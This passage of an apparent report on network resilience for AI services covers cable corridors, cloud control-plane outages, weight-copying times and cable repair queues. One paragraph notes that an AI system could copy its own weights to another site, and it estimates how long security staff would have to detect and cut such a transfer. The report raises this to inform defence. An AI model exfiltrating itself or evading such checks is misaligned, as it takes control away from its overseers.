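| One short video to analyze | 1.3 megabytes | about 960 |

A service reduced to a low-capacity route could therefore keep most of its text users by turning off images and video and sending each answer in one piece. The needs of agents are harder to judge. Apart from one large file download, Nguyen and colleagues' coding agent received data more slowly than an ordinary streamed chat, but an agent that reads many web pages or moves files across the border would need much more capacity.

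Poor links slow data-heavy uses much more than light ones. In Bouazizi's tests on a simulated 1 Mbps connection with added delay and data loss, streamed chats took 46% longer, and the first words arrived after 1.8 seconds instead of 0.35. Video analysis took almost ten times as long, about 50 seconds instead of 5. Transferring its 1.3 megabytes at 1 Mbps takes only about 10 seconds, so most of the slowdown probably came from the added delay and from resending lost data.

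Text also shares the route with other traffic. In September 2025, fiber faults in Bulgaria reduced the capacity between Google's site in Sofia and the rest of its network. Hicks reports that the remaining links could not carry the load, and for about an hour people in Bulgaria, Greece and Turkey had trouble with search, e-mail and maps as well as video. Google's engineers ended the disruption by manually redirecting traffic to neighboring sites. Similar congestion probably delayed the Matsu Islands' text messages in 2023. The calculation for text holds only if the network operator gives text priority or limits heavier traffic.

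### Copying the model itself

An operator can avoid sending requests abroad by copying the model's weights into the country once. One terabyte is 8 terabits, so a 100 Gbps link carries it in 80 seconds. For the 5.6 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3, the time depends on the link:

| Bandwidth | Time to copy 5.6 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 Gbps | 75 minutes |
| 1 Gbps | 12.4 hours |
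| 100 Mbps | 5.2 days |

These are minimum times for a link that carries nothing else. An operator could still copy a model into the country over a badly damaged network if the developer agrees to release the weights. Having enough chips in the country to run it is harder, and nobody can arrange that in the days after a cable breaks.

The same transfer times apply to a thief stealing the weights or an AI system trying to copy itself to another site. At 100 Gbps, security staff would have less than eight minutes to notice the transfer and cut the link. Limiting outgoing traffic to 1 Gbps would give them half a day and still allow about 280,000 streamed tokens a second.

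### Logins, names and management commands

A model running in a local datacenter can still depend on a distant datacenter. Cloud companies divide their systems into a *data plane*, which does the everyday work of running servers and checking logins, and a *control plane*, which makes changes such as adding a user or starting a server. The data plane normally runs in each region, but parts of the control plane exist in only one place.

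Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs some of its worldwide functions from Northern Virginia. A single system there handles changes to users and permissions for all of its commercial regions, according to AWS documentation. Customers anywhere who create or delete a storage folder, known as a bucket, also depend on Virginia, because each bucket's name must be unique worldwide (AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*). Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* warns that a company trying to move its users out of Virginia by editing its Domain Name System (DNS) records has to send the edit to Virginia.

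An outage in October 2025 showed how far such dependence reaches, even though no cable broke. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 in the software that maintains the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Several copies of a program apply updated lists of addresses to this record. One copy fell far behind and overwrote a new list with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the record empty. Other machines could no longer find the database, and engineers had to repair the record by hand because the software could not.

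AWS restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted 14.5 hours. The system that starts new servers had lost track of the machines it managed, and it collapsed under the backlog when the database came back. Servers already running stayed healthy. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

Some of the failures occurred far from Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers could not log in to the management website in other regions. Users who logged in to Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, through the central identity system could not run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. AWS moved its customer support system to another region as planned, but a supporting program returned invalid account data and locked out legitimate customers.

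A cable cut that separated a country from Virginia would reproduce only part of this. The systems in Virginia would keep working for everyone else, and a healthy local region could still start servers. But the country would lose the central functions, and a cable takes longer to repair than a DNS record. According to AWS's *Appendix A*, a guide for customers, existing users can still log in and existing permissions still apply when the identity control plane fails, but administrators may be unable to add users or change permissions. AWS therefore advises customers to create an emergency administrator account in advance and lock its password in a vault.

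### Three ways to host a model

The worst case for any AI service is the loss of every external link. It is rare, but some countries have come close. In March 2024 an underwater landslide damaged four cables off West Africa, and 13 countries lost connectivity, some of them almost entirely, as Munga (2026), in *The UN's AI Agenda Must Prioritize Undersea Cables*, recounts. What an AI service would lose depends on where the model runs and who manages it:

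| If all external links fail | Model hosted only abroad | Local copy, managed from abroad | Copy run entirely inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to users | Stop at once | Continue while local systems can check logins | Continue |
| New users and changed permissions | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| Billing | Stops | Stops, or resumes later from local records | Continues |
| Foreign websites and tools | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
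| New versions from a foreign developer | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Who can stop the model | The operator abroad | Local staff, if they have the access they need | Local operator |

If a model is hosted only abroad, a satellite link is the only quick way to restore access. At the streaming rates above, a 100 Mbps satellite connection could serve about 570 people at once, enough for a ministry or a hospital. The same connection would carry about 3 million tokens a second if they were sent as raw text.

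A local copy managed from abroad is harder to predict. If its software checks a license or an account balance in another country before each answer, the service stops as suddenly as if the model were abroad. Otherwise it may run for some time and then degrade. In the October 2025 outage, for example, temporary credentials expired on servers in some Redshift clusters, and the software tried to replace the servers. No new ones could start, so the clusters stopped answering queries, and AWS did not finish restoring them until 28 hours after the outage began. If stop commands also come only from abroad, nobody could halt the local copy remotely while it kept running.

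The European Union has a copy of AWS's cloud run entirely inside its territory, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened its first region in Brandenburg, Germany, in 2026. According to AWS's *Design approach*, it has its own billing, account and identity systems and is designed to operate indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* comments that buyers will want to test this in practice. The most convincing test would be to disconnect the region for longer than its credentials and certificates last, because a shorter test would miss slow failures like the one that hit Redshift.

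Running AI services entirely within one country also has drawbacks. Each country needs its own chips, staff and spare capacity, and a local datacenter can become a target, as the campuses in the Gulf did in 2026. A foreign owner would still answer to its own government.

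## Where cables and fiber routes converge

Two links owned by different companies can lie in the same trench or come ashore on the same beach. One accident can then cut both an operator's main link and the one it bought as a backup.

### Why routes cluster

Cable companies tend to choose the same paths across the seabed because they all look for the safest one. They avoid steep slopes, geothermal vents, fault zones, fishing grounds and anchorages, according to TeleGeography. This leaves few good approaches near a busy coast, and only a single strait between some regions. According to a European Commission expert group cited by Porcellacchia and colleagues, 90% of data between Europe and Asia passes through Red Sea cables.

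Permits further limit where cables can land. A company landing a cable in the United States must deal with federal, state and local agencies, with none in overall charge, so a site that other cables already use is less risky. Marine reserves and offshore energy projects can confine new cables to the remaining space. Some governments set up cable protection zones, but TeleGeography notes that operators generally dislike mandatory ones because they pack cables together, so one accident can damage several.

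Cables have to reach customers, most of whom connect in exchange buildings in a few large cities. A ship on one coastal passage west of Britain would cross about 20 cables. Atlantic cables used to land mostly in New York and New Jersey, but newer ones reach Virginia and South Carolina, and others will soon reach Florida and Maryland.

On land, a fiber route needs a continuous strip of ground that a company has permission to dig up. Roads and railways provide one. Because digging costs far more than the fiber, companies often run their cables through the same pipe or trench, called a conduit.

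### Estimating the traffic in each corridor

A cable map shows where cables run but not how much data each one carries. *Digital Chokepoints*, a July 2026 study by Porcellacchia and colleagues, estimates these amounts with a model of the world's network in 2023.

The researchers first had to work out where the cables lie, since companies publish landing points but seldom exact seabed routes. For each cable, they computed the least-cost path across the seabed, given its relief. Across 604 cable systems, the computed path was typically 3% longer than the length the owners declare. International land routes were harder to find. The researchers tried 9,690 combinations of possible land links and kept the one that best reproduced measured delays between cities. This cut the typical error in the predicted delays from 46 to 30 milliseconds.

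The second ingredient was demand. TeleGeography supplied estimates of the peak amount of data that each pair of countries exchanges. In the model, firms use less data from places that take longer to reach, and delay on a link grows as the link fills:

> delay = delay on an empty link × [1 + 0.24 × (traffic ÷ capacity)²]

Delay is 6% higher on a half-full link than on an empty one, 24% higher on a full link, and about twice as high on a link with twice as much traffic as capacity. The researchers estimated the 24% figure from daily changes in delay. Traffic on a route peaks in the evening and falls at night while the cables stay the same, so these changes measure congestion.

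Each flow then takes the fastest path available, which slows that path for others and causes some of them to switch. The calculation continues until no flow could arrive sooner by another route. To simulate a cut, the researchers remove the cables and solve the model again. They then convert the extra delay into lost income. For small changes, a country loses about half a percent of its income for each 1% rise in the average delay to its data sources, including domestic ones. If a tenth of its data took 20% longer to arrive, the average delay would rise by 2% and income would fall by about 1%.

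This large loss from slightly slower data follows from the assumption that a 1% increase in data use raises output by about 0.5%. Telecommunications spending is only about 1.3% of GDP, but the researchers also count the time workers spend waiting, and they infer the total from the prices of firms that control access to a country's network. Their plausible range for the 0.5% figure is 0.31% to 0.59%, so the income figures are better for comparing cuts than for predicting the loss from any one of them.

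Three checks test the routing:

- *Observed paths.* Traceroute is a tool that lists the routers a message passes through. When the model sent traffic between two cities over a certain cable, traceroutes between those cities showed the cable 31% of the time, against 3.6% for cables the model did not choose. For city pairs with at least five traceroutes, the figure rose to 54%; random guesses among cables in the right regions would have scored 14%.
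- *Prices.* The model implies that the price of a leased line rises in proportion to its delay, and in real price quotes it did.
- *Installed equipment.* Owners had installed more transmission equipment, relative to a cable's maximum, on cables that the model loads heavily. The match was loose, with about 13% of the variation explained.

So the model is often wrong about which cable a message uses. Its totals for a whole corridor should be more reliable, because a flow assigned to the wrong cable usually still passes through the same waters.

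### What a large cut would interrupt

The loss of a single cable is nearly costless in the model, but the picture changes when many cables in one corridor fail together:

| Corridor | Cables | Share of global traffic on all of them | Share on the 15 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Channel and approaches to Britain | 44 | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| US East Coast, New York to Virginia | 32 | 20.4% | 19.8% |
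| Strait of Malacca and Singapore | 29 | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Central Mediterranean | 32 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Mediterranean approach to Suez | 13 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Around Taiwan | 17 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Red Sea | 17 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Cutting 15 cables in either of the top two corridors would therefore disrupt 20 to 25% of global data flows. This figure includes traffic that could be rerouted. The rows also overlap, since a message from New York to London passes through both of the busiest corridors.

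The researchers also divided the oceans into cells of two degrees of latitude and longitude, roughly 200 km on a side. They split each cable's traffic equally among the cells it crosses, so a short cable counts more in each cell than an Atlantic cable with the same traffic. By this measure, the busiest cell is in the Irish Sea, with 8.2% of global traffic. The 18 cables in one cell off New York carry 10.4% of global traffic when each cable's full traffic is counted.

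When the researchers cut every cable in one cell at a time, the most harmful cuts were in the Strait of Malacca, the Red Sea and Suez, and the North Atlantic east of Newfoundland. Cuts in the East and South China Seas did less harm, even though those cells carry a great deal of data, because other cables lie far enough away to escape the cut and carry the traffic. A cut across the whole South China Sea would disable 82 cable systems and remove those alternatives, and the losses would reach countries in Africa and the Near East.

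The study uses Taiwan as its example of a place that cannot reroute its traffic. Taiwan has 14 international cables with a total capacity of about 83 Tbps. The simulation disables every cable in the Taiwan Strait or within 100 km of the island. This comes to 20 cables, presumably because some pass by without landing. The simulation also assumes that satellites carry 1% of the earlier traffic, though Taiwan's existing satellite links have only about 0.0025% of the capacity of its cables. Taiwan's loss exceeds 2.2, apparently in percent of income, the unit used in the study's other maps, while its neighbors lose little.

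The model gives a loss of only a few percent for an island that is almost cut off because firms in the model replace foreign data with domestic data. If foreign sources supply a tenth of a country's data, allowing for delay, and all of them disappear, the study's formula gives a loss of 2 to 3.5% of income, depending on how easily firms switch. This may be reasonable for ordinary web traffic over a long period, but a company whose AI model runs only in a foreign datacenter has no domestic copy to switch to and loses the service.

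The model's treatment of congestion probably also makes large cuts look milder than they are. In the model, a link can carry twice its capacity with twice the delay, but a real link drops the excess traffic, as happened in September 2025 when Google's remaining fiber into Sofia could not carry the load. The model also lets any traffic use any open cable, whereas in practice a company needs a contract and working equipment at both ends. It compares the network before a cut with the network after everyone has adjusted, so it leaves out the hours or days of adjustment and counts the same loss for a long outage as for a short one.

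### When a backup shares the same risk

The model covers whole corridors, but a company buying two links wants to know whether those two could fail together. Engineers usually compare the networks and connections each path uses, and call the paths diverse if the lists have nothing in common. This doesn't settle the question, because both networks may rent fiber in the same trench.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, call this gap "illusory resilience" and define an index for it. They list every physical part that each path uses, such as trenches, buildings and landing zones, and give each part a weight for how hazardous it is:

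> index = total weight of the parts both paths use ÷ total weight of the parts either path uses

Suppose two paths leave a city through the same trench, which runs past many building sites and has a weight of 3. Each path then has its own long trench, with a weight of 2, and its own exchange building, with a weight of 1. The shared weight is 3 and the total is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9, so the index is 0.33. If both paths used the same exchange building, the shared weight would be 4, the total 8 and the index 0.5. The index is not the chance of a joint failure. Even at 0.33, one excavator in the shared trench can cut both paths.

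Nobody outside the carriers can calculate the index for real links, because carriers keep their exact routes private. Sahoo and Acharya therefore looked for signs of overlap in public data. They set the rule for each sign before testing how often that sign appeared where shared risk was unlikely.

The clearest sign came from the coast. They took 68 submarine cable systems in twelve intercontinental corridors and counted the pairs with landing points inside the same 25 km zone:

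| Pairs that share a landing zone | Corridors |
|---|---|
| 100% | East Asia; India to the Gulf |
| 81% | Red Sea; Australia |
| 67 to 71% | East Africa; Caribbean; Baltic |
| 50 to 57% | West Africa; Pacific crossing; Southeast Asia |
| 40% | United States to South America |
| 31% | Atlantic crossing |

About one in three pairs of Atlantic cables share a landing zone, compared with four in five pairs in the Red Sea and 10% of pairs from different corridors. Two corridors reach 100%, but each has only four cables and therefore six pairs. The choice of a 25 km zone affects the results in some places. In Southeast Asia, the share rises from 40% with a 10 km zone to 70% with a 50 km zone, while the Atlantic and Red Sea figures do not change. In each of the two largest clusters, one in Singapore and one in Japan, eleven cable systems come ashore within a single zone.

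The low Atlantic figure fits the spread of landing sites that TeleGeography describes. It is also consistent with the 20% of global traffic on the US East Coast, because Porcellacchia and colleagues drew a single corridor from New York to Virginia. Landing sites far enough apart to escape a single storm or dragged anchor can still be within reach of a coordinated attack.

Sahoo and Acharya tested the 25 km rule on eleven pairs of cables that broke together in 2024. The rule identified ten of them. It missed a pair of Baltic cables whose landing points are 357 km apart. Those cables probably broke because one ship dragged its anchor across both.

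The ten pairs support the rule less than their number suggests, because they come from only three events. One of these, off West Africa, broke four cables and so produced six of the pairs. In the corridors where the events happened, between 57 and 81% of all pairs satisfy the rule, so most pairs would have satisfied it whichever cables had broken. Two of the three Red Sea pairs are also doubtful, because Seacom is among the damaged cables in the paper's text, but the paper's list of pairs has SMW-5 instead. The rule also doesn't account for where the damage happened. The East African cables did break near a landing they share, but the suspected cause off West Africa was an undersea rock slide.

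Outsiders also cannot learn which networks share a cable by comparing when they withdraw routes, even after the cable breaks. A network that loses a route announces the withdrawal through the routing protocol BGP. Sahoo and Acharya checked twelve pairs of networks around five physical incidents in 2024 and found no pair with bursts of withdrawals in the same minute. When they shifted one network's record in time at random, bursts coincided in 44% of trials, so a match would have been weak evidence of a shared cable. The networks that lost a cable withdrew routes in waves over many minutes, amid many unrelated withdrawals. Public monitors logged about 648,000 withdrawals in one hour around the Red Sea cuts.

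### Trenches and buildings on land

The best-known map of shared land routes, *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015), is more than ten years old. It covers the long-haul fiber of 20 internet providers in the continental United States. Nine providers had published detailed maps, and the researchers pieced together the other eleven's routes from public records such as permits, environmental reviews and leases. For example, a city council's project photographs showed two companies' fiber in the same place.

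"InterTubes", a 2015 study of long-haul fiber in the United States, mapped 542 conduits used by 20 providers. It found that 90% of the conduits held fiber from at least two providers and more than half held fiber from at least four. Twelve held fiber from more than 17. Some of these ran between large neighboring cities, and others crossed obstacles such as the Rocky Mountains, where few routes exist. Fiber followed roads more often than railways, and in a few places it followed oil or gas pipelines. Actual sharing may be higher, because internet measurements suggested that one conduit with 18 known providers also carried traffic for 13 more.

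The 90% figure is inflated, though, by the rule the researchers used to choose conduits. They counted a conduit as long-haul if it was at least 30 miles long, connected cities of at least 100,000 people, or was used by at least two providers. A short conduit between small towns therefore entered the map only if companies shared it. The rule does not inflate the figures for the twelve most crowded conduits.

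Gaps in the map also matter for AI datacenters that are far apart, because a training run split between two distant cities would use the kind of long route for which the map has the least detail. According to *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018), the InterTubes data lacked exact paths for 31 links. These were only 6% of the links but 33% of the total distance, because they were long, mostly east-west routes. The same study found that the conduits with known paths were typically 20% longer than a straight line between their ends.

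Lang, Roughan and Ye (2026) apply a similar method to Australia in *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model*. They mapped the networks of six providers between 13 cities and towns and assumed that all fiber along the same road or railway would fail together, which gave 51 shared segments, including 16 submarine cables. Nine of the segments carry all six providers, and together these nine connect all eight state and territory capitals.

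The researchers then removed segments and checked whether every city could still reach every other. No single failure cut off a city, but 15 of the 1,275 possible pairs of failures (1.2%) did. Another 96 pairs split at least one provider's own network, but its traffic could cross to a competitor's network at an exchange. Hobart, in Tasmania, was the most exposed capital because every provider depends on the same few routes there.

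Companies that share trenches can thus still back each other up, provided they connect elsewhere. The test was lenient in some ways. Lang and colleagues included planned links, assumed that providers would carry each other's traffic, and checked whether a path existed but not whether it had enough capacity. A path with a hundredth of the normal bandwidth would count as a success, which is reasonable for e-mail but not for a synchronous training run. They also did not test the loss of an exchange, although rerouting between providers depends on these buildings.

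In their audit, Sahoo and Acharya compared the buildings in which 47 large network operators say they have equipment. For each pair of operators, they divided the number of buildings that both list by the number that either lists. This ratio averaged 0.094 for pairs in the same region and 0.024 for pairs in different regions. The highest ratio, 0.42, was for two operators in East Africa that share 14 buildings and that a customer might well consider as alternatives to each other.

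Operators are far more concentrated at a few sites than these averages suggest. One campus in Marseille houses equipment from 18 operators, more than a third of the sample, which makes 153 operator pairs. Five other sites, in different cities, each house 16 or 17 operators. A fire or power failure at one of these sites could affect many supposed alternatives at once. However, the listings come from the operators themselves, and having equipment in a building does not mean that a given customer's data passes through it.

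### Whether this applies to private AI links

Most of these findings concern networks that carry general internet traffic. AI companies increasingly use private links, which reserve whole fibers or wavelengths for one customer, but these fibers usually share trenches with other companies' cables. Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Atlanta, for example, includes fiber that the company bought years ago, and some of it probably lies in conduits that other companies also use.

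Owning a whole cable does not remove the exposure either. CircleID's *Google and Meta Undersea Cables Rank Among Pacific's Most Vulnerable to Sabotage* describes an index, made for a US congressional advisory body, that scores Pacific cables on water depth, shipping traffic, ownership, nearness to Chinese maritime claims and connections to Taiwan. Planned Google and Meta cables scored as highly exposed. Most of the criteria concern a cable's route, and cables that reach the same countries must cross much the same waters.

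The traffic model carries over less well. Its demand figures probably include a great deal of private traffic, since cloud and content companies use most international capacity. But the traceroutes that support its routing follow paths on the public internet and would not show how Google or Microsoft moves data between its own datacenters. The finding that losing one cable has almost no effect also assumes that traffic can move freely between cables. That is nearly true for a company with stakes in dozens of them, but a single break could be serious for a smaller AI developer that leases capacity on one or two, even if it hardly affects the rest of the world.

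The corridors that matter most depend on the workload. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calls submarine cables "the most concentrated point of risk" and argues that a country that relies on them cannot solve this problem with computers or software alone. This is true of countries whose people use models hosted abroad, unless they can run copies at home. The largest synchronous training runs stay on land, so shared conduits are a bigger risk to them than shared landing zones.

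Unlike ordinary customers, an AI company that spends billions on fiber can demand the exact route from the seller or dig a separate trench, so AI companies' networks may be better separated than the 2015 map suggests. Outsiders have no good way to check. Sahoo and Acharya propose comparing the delay on two links between the same cities, since each millisecond of round trip corresponds to about 102 km of fiber. Different delays would suggest different routes, but equal delays would only be a reason to ask the carrier for a map, because two separate trenches can have the same length. They have not yet tested the method, and only the companies using a private link could measure its delay.

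## How cables fail and how they are repaired

A submarine cable fails somewhere in the world about four times a week, usually after a fishing boat or a ship's anchor has struck it. TeleGeography's *Is It Sabotage?* reports an average of 199 faults a year from 2010 to 2023. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports just over 170 repairs in 2025 on its page *Submarine cable resilience*.

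These figures come from the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), the main association of cable owners and repair companies. According to the ICPC's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the network grew from 1 million km in 2014 to about 1.7 million km in 2025, while faults stayed between 150 and 200 a year. The rate is now about one fault a year for every 10,000 km of cable, compared with one for every 5,000 to 7,000 km in 2014. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) suggests that owners have chosen safer routes, buried cables deeper and retired old ones.

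About 600 cable systems are in service, so the average cable fails roughly once every three years. An AI company with capacity on ten cables should expect about three faults a year, and more if its cables run through Southeast Asian waters, where slightly more than half of all repairs occur, according to Constable and colleagues.

### What damages cables

Fishing causes about 40% of faults and anchors about 25%, according to ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), which the agency prepared with ICPC. Global Marine Group's *Cable faults, climate change and collaboration* covers the past 25 years and gives fishing a larger share:

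| Cause | Share of faults over 25 years |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 48% |
| Anchors | 19% |
| Failures in the cable system itself | about 10% |
| Earthquakes and other seismic activity | 7% |
| Abrasion | 4% |

Better evidence may explain part of the difference. Most large ships now broadcast their position through a transponder system called AIS, and their tracks have shown that anchors caused many faults that cable owners had blamed on fishing. BGR's *How Often Do Ship Anchors Break Undersea Internet Cables?* cites an ICPC estimate that dragged anchors alone cause about 30% of faults, or some 60 a year.

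The heavy gear that holds fishing nets open or fixes them to the seabed can snag a cable, though the nets themselves do little harm. In the East China Sea, crews hold one type of net in place with anchors that sink up to 3 m into soft mud. ITU attributes about 15% of the world's cable faults to this method. Ships can also drag an anchor a long way without the crew noticing. In 2008 an oil tanker off Sicily dragged one for 300 km and damaged six cables.

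About half of all faults are *shunt faults*, in which damaged insulation lets the electric current that powers the amplifiers escape into the sea. The fibers may be unharmed. Some shunt faults only weaken the signal, so the owner can plan the repair while the cable still carries data.

TeleGeography reports that 43% of cable faults happen within 12 nautical miles of a coast and 98% within 200. Less than 5% of repairs take place deeper than 5,000 m. Most of an ocean cable's length is therefore fairly safe, and the risk is greatest near land, where cables also run closest together.

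Natural hazards cause fewer faults but can break many cables at once. Earthquakes usually damage cables by setting off landslides or fast currents of mud and sand, which can sweep across every cable on a slope. ITU counts 13 cable faults within hours of the 2006 Pingtung earthquake, off southern Taiwan.

ICPC puts deliberate damage at less than 1% of faults, or fewer than two a year. This figure includes theft, vandalism and some incidents whose intent nobody could verify.

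### How the industry counts faults

Companies that run cable maintenance agreements and other repair authorities send ICPC their records without naming the cables or owners (ICPC, 2026). One analysis of this data covers 3,053 valid repair records from 2007 to 2024, or about 170 a year. If the true average was close to 200, roughly one repair in seven is missing or lacks usable data.

The records count repairs, so a ship that damages four cables with one anchor adds four to the total. A fault that an owner never repairs, perhaps because the cable is close to retirement, would not appear. ITU also notes that operators may classify a minor shunt fault differently. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because owners keep their fault data confidential and seldom announce faults that customers did not notice.

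The share of deliberate damage is the least reliable figure. ICPC does not investigate causes and holds no data on sabotage by states, so a deliberately dragged anchor would normally be recorded as an anchor fault. Even if ten deliberate cuts a year were recorded as accidents, deliberate damage would still be only about 5% of the total. However, ten cuts in one corridor in the same week would do far more harm than ten spread around the world over a year.

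### A repair step by step

ITU divides a repair into seven stages:

| Stage | Typical time | What can prolong it |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the fault | 1 to 3 days | Branched cables, inexperienced staff |
| Preparing the ship, spares and permits | 3 to 5 days | Slow permits, customs, other faults in the queue |
| Sailing to the fault | 2 to 5 days | More than 10 days in remote regions |
| Lifting the cable | Hours to several days | Deep water, cables buried by a landslide |
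| Splicing | 1 to 3 days | Bad weather, large numbers of fibers |
| Lowering and reburying the cable | 1 to 2 days | Hard seabed |
| Final tests | Under 1 day | Power problems |

If nothing goes wrong, the stages add up to between one and three weeks.

Engineers at the landing station locate a broken fiber by sending pulses of light down it and timing the reflection. Light takes about 10 microseconds to travel 1 km and back, so a reflection after 10 milliseconds means the break is 1,000 km away. This method may not work for a shunt fault, because the fiber can be intact. Engineers instead measure the voltage needed to push the usual current as far as the leak. The Atlantic cable described earlier needs about 1.6 volts per kilometer, so an error of 10 volts would shift the estimated position by about 6 km.

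The repair company then checks which ship is free, loads spare cable and applies for permits. At the site, the crew usually drags a hook across the seabed to catch the cable. If the cable isn't already severed, they normally cut it, because it has too little slack to reach the surface in one piece. They raise the ends, remove the damaged part and insert a length of spare cable, which requires two joints. In a cable with 24 fiber pairs, the crew must fuse 48 glass fibers one by one for each joint. The ship has to hold its position for a day or more per joint, so the crew needs calm weather.

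In shallow water, a remotely operated vehicle then buries the repaired section with water jets. The average repair costs between $1 million and $3 million, according to an ICPC figure in Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity*.

Some repairs are far harder. After the 2011 earthquake off Japan, a crew needed more than 10 days to recover one deep cable that mud had probably buried. They had to abandon 42 km of it and an amplifier on the seabed.

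### Why repairs start later than they used to

The wait before a repair starts is now often longer than the repair itself. ITU reports that the average wait rose from under 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. In the records from 2007 to 2024, the median time before a ship set out was only 8 days, but a few very long delays raised the average to 22.7. The longest lasted 947 days, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene*, a summary of a conference session.

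ITU and TeleGeography mainly blame permits for repair delays. Some countries apply rules meant for cargo ships to foreign repair ships, or require visas for the crew and customs clearance for the spare cable. In the United Kingdom, operators can start an emergency repair at once and notify the authorities within 24 hours, according to Digital Watch's *Panel 1* (2026). The typical wait there is under 4 days.

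The evidence that permits are the main cause of delay is incomplete. In TeleGeography's data, most of the delay falls between the report of a fault and the ship's departure, but a ship can also leave late because it is busy elsewhere. ITU argues that permits must be the main cause because the numbers of faults and ships have not changed. But faults have moved from Europe and the Atlantic toward Asia, according to Digital Watch's *Experts call for better protection of submarine internet cables*, and Asian waters have both slower permits and longer queues for repair ships.

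Longer waits also make it more likely that a second cable fails before the first is repaired. Suppose two cables each fail once every three years, independently of each other, and the repair work takes a week. Both are then down at the same time for an average of about 5 hours a year if the wait is 20 days, and about 24 hours a year if it is 50 days.

### The repair fleet

About 70 ships worldwide can repair cables, but the ITU counts only 20 to 25 that mainly do repairs. Constable and colleagues count 62 ships working on telecom cables, of which 26 lay new ones, 19 stand by for repairs under contract, and most of the rest do both.

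Many of the ships are old. Constable and colleagues expect 64% of the repair ships to reach the end of a 40-year working life by 2040. Older ships spend more time in dry dock, which makes them available for 15 to 20% less of the year.

Cable owners in a region usually share standby ships through a maintenance agreement. Each owner pays a yearly fee based on the length of its cable in the region, plus the cost of each call-out. Owners of private cables, including the large cloud companies, increasingly sign contracts with a repair company instead, which gives them more control over which fault the ship repairs first. ITU warns that when several faults compete, ships tend to go to the busiest and most profitable routes, so poorer regions wait longest.

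Nikolich and Gallo (2026) write in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* that about 22 repair ships easily handle the normal number of faults. With 200 faults a year, each ship would average about nine repairs, or one every 40 days. If a repair takes two weeks including the voyage, each ship would be busy about a third of the time.

Repair ships are not always close to a fault or free to fix it. Only one dedicated repair ship is permanently based in Africa, in Cape Town, and it serves the whole continent. The ITU estimates that a ship can often deal with a fault in the North Atlantic within 3 to 5 days but needs 12 to 18 days for one off West Africa. In Southeast Asia, repair ships are often busy for 80 to 90% of the year, so cable owners have to queue.

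A standard formula from queueing theory shows why this matters. For one ship, with faults arriving at random and repair times that vary widely:

> average wait = average repair time × (share of time busy) ÷ (share of time idle)

If a repair takes 10 days and the ship is busy 60% of the time, the average wait is 15 days. At 80% it is 40 days, and at 90% it is 90 days. Real waits are shorter where several ships share the work, but they still rise faster and faster as the ships get busier. Constable and colleagues cap the time ships are busy at 60% when calculating how many a region needs.

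### Why several cuts at once are worse than their sum

When one cable fails, its owner moves the traffic to spare capacity on other cables. When several fail at once, this spare capacity runs out and the owners have to wait in line for the same repair ships, crews and spare parts.

Suppose a corridor has eight cables of equal capacity and one repair ship. It takes 2 days to locate a fault, 4 to prepare the ship, 3 to sail to the site and 5 to do the work at sea, so a single fault puts a cable out of service for 14 days. If five cables fail together, engineers can locate all five faults and request all the permits in the first week, so the first cable still returns to service on day 14. The ship then needs a day to reach each further fault and 5 days to repair it, so the other cables return on days 20, 26, 32 and 38.

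Five separate faults, each with the ship free, would cause 5 × 14 = 70 cable-days of outage. Five simultaneous ones cause 14 + 20 + 26 + 32 + 38 = 130. The effect on traffic depends on how full the cables were:

| Days after the cuts | Cables working | Traffic carried if cables were half full | Traffic carried if cables were 80% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 3 | 75% | 47% |
| 14 to 20 | 4 | 100% | 63% |
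| 20 to 26 | 5 | 100% | 78% |
| 26 to 32 | 6 | 100% | 94% |
| 32 to 38 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

A single fault would have left seven cables, enough to carry all the traffic in both cases. Five faults spread over several years would therefore interrupt no traffic, but five on the same day would cause a shortage lasting from two to nearly five weeks. The three remaining cables would still have ample room for chatbot text if operators gave it priority. The shortage would mostly affect video, large file transfers and the copying of data between datacenters.

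A shortage of spare parts can lengthen the queue. A replacement section has to match the damaged cable's fibers and construction, so spares for one cable often do not fit another. If the ship in the example could carry spares for only two repairs and needed a week to fetch more, the cables would return to service on days 14, 20, 32, 38 and 50. If the depot ran out, the delay could be much longer, because manufacturers take months, sometimes more than a year, to make custom parts.

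Skilled workers are also scarce. The ITU estimates that fewer than 1,000 people are fully qualified in the standard method of joining cables. Neighboring regions can lend a ship and crew in a large incident, but that leaves them with fewer ships and crews to repair their own cables.

Nikolich and Gallo report that five of Vietnam's international cables failed within a short time in February 2023, and that it took nine months to restore them all.

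### Incidents since 2023

The faults that become public are not typical, since they either interrupted service or raised suspicions. Even among these, users often noticed little:

| Date | Cables | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Both cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands | Internet access almost lost |
| February 2024 | Three in the Red Sea, including AAE-1 and EIG | Slower connections on some routes |
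| March 2024 | Four off West Africa: ACE, MainOne, SAT-3 and WACS | Severe outages in several countries |
| November 2024 | Two in the Baltic: Finland to Germany and Lithuania to Sweden | Almost nothing |
| January 2025 | One in the Baltic: Sweden to Latvia | Little |
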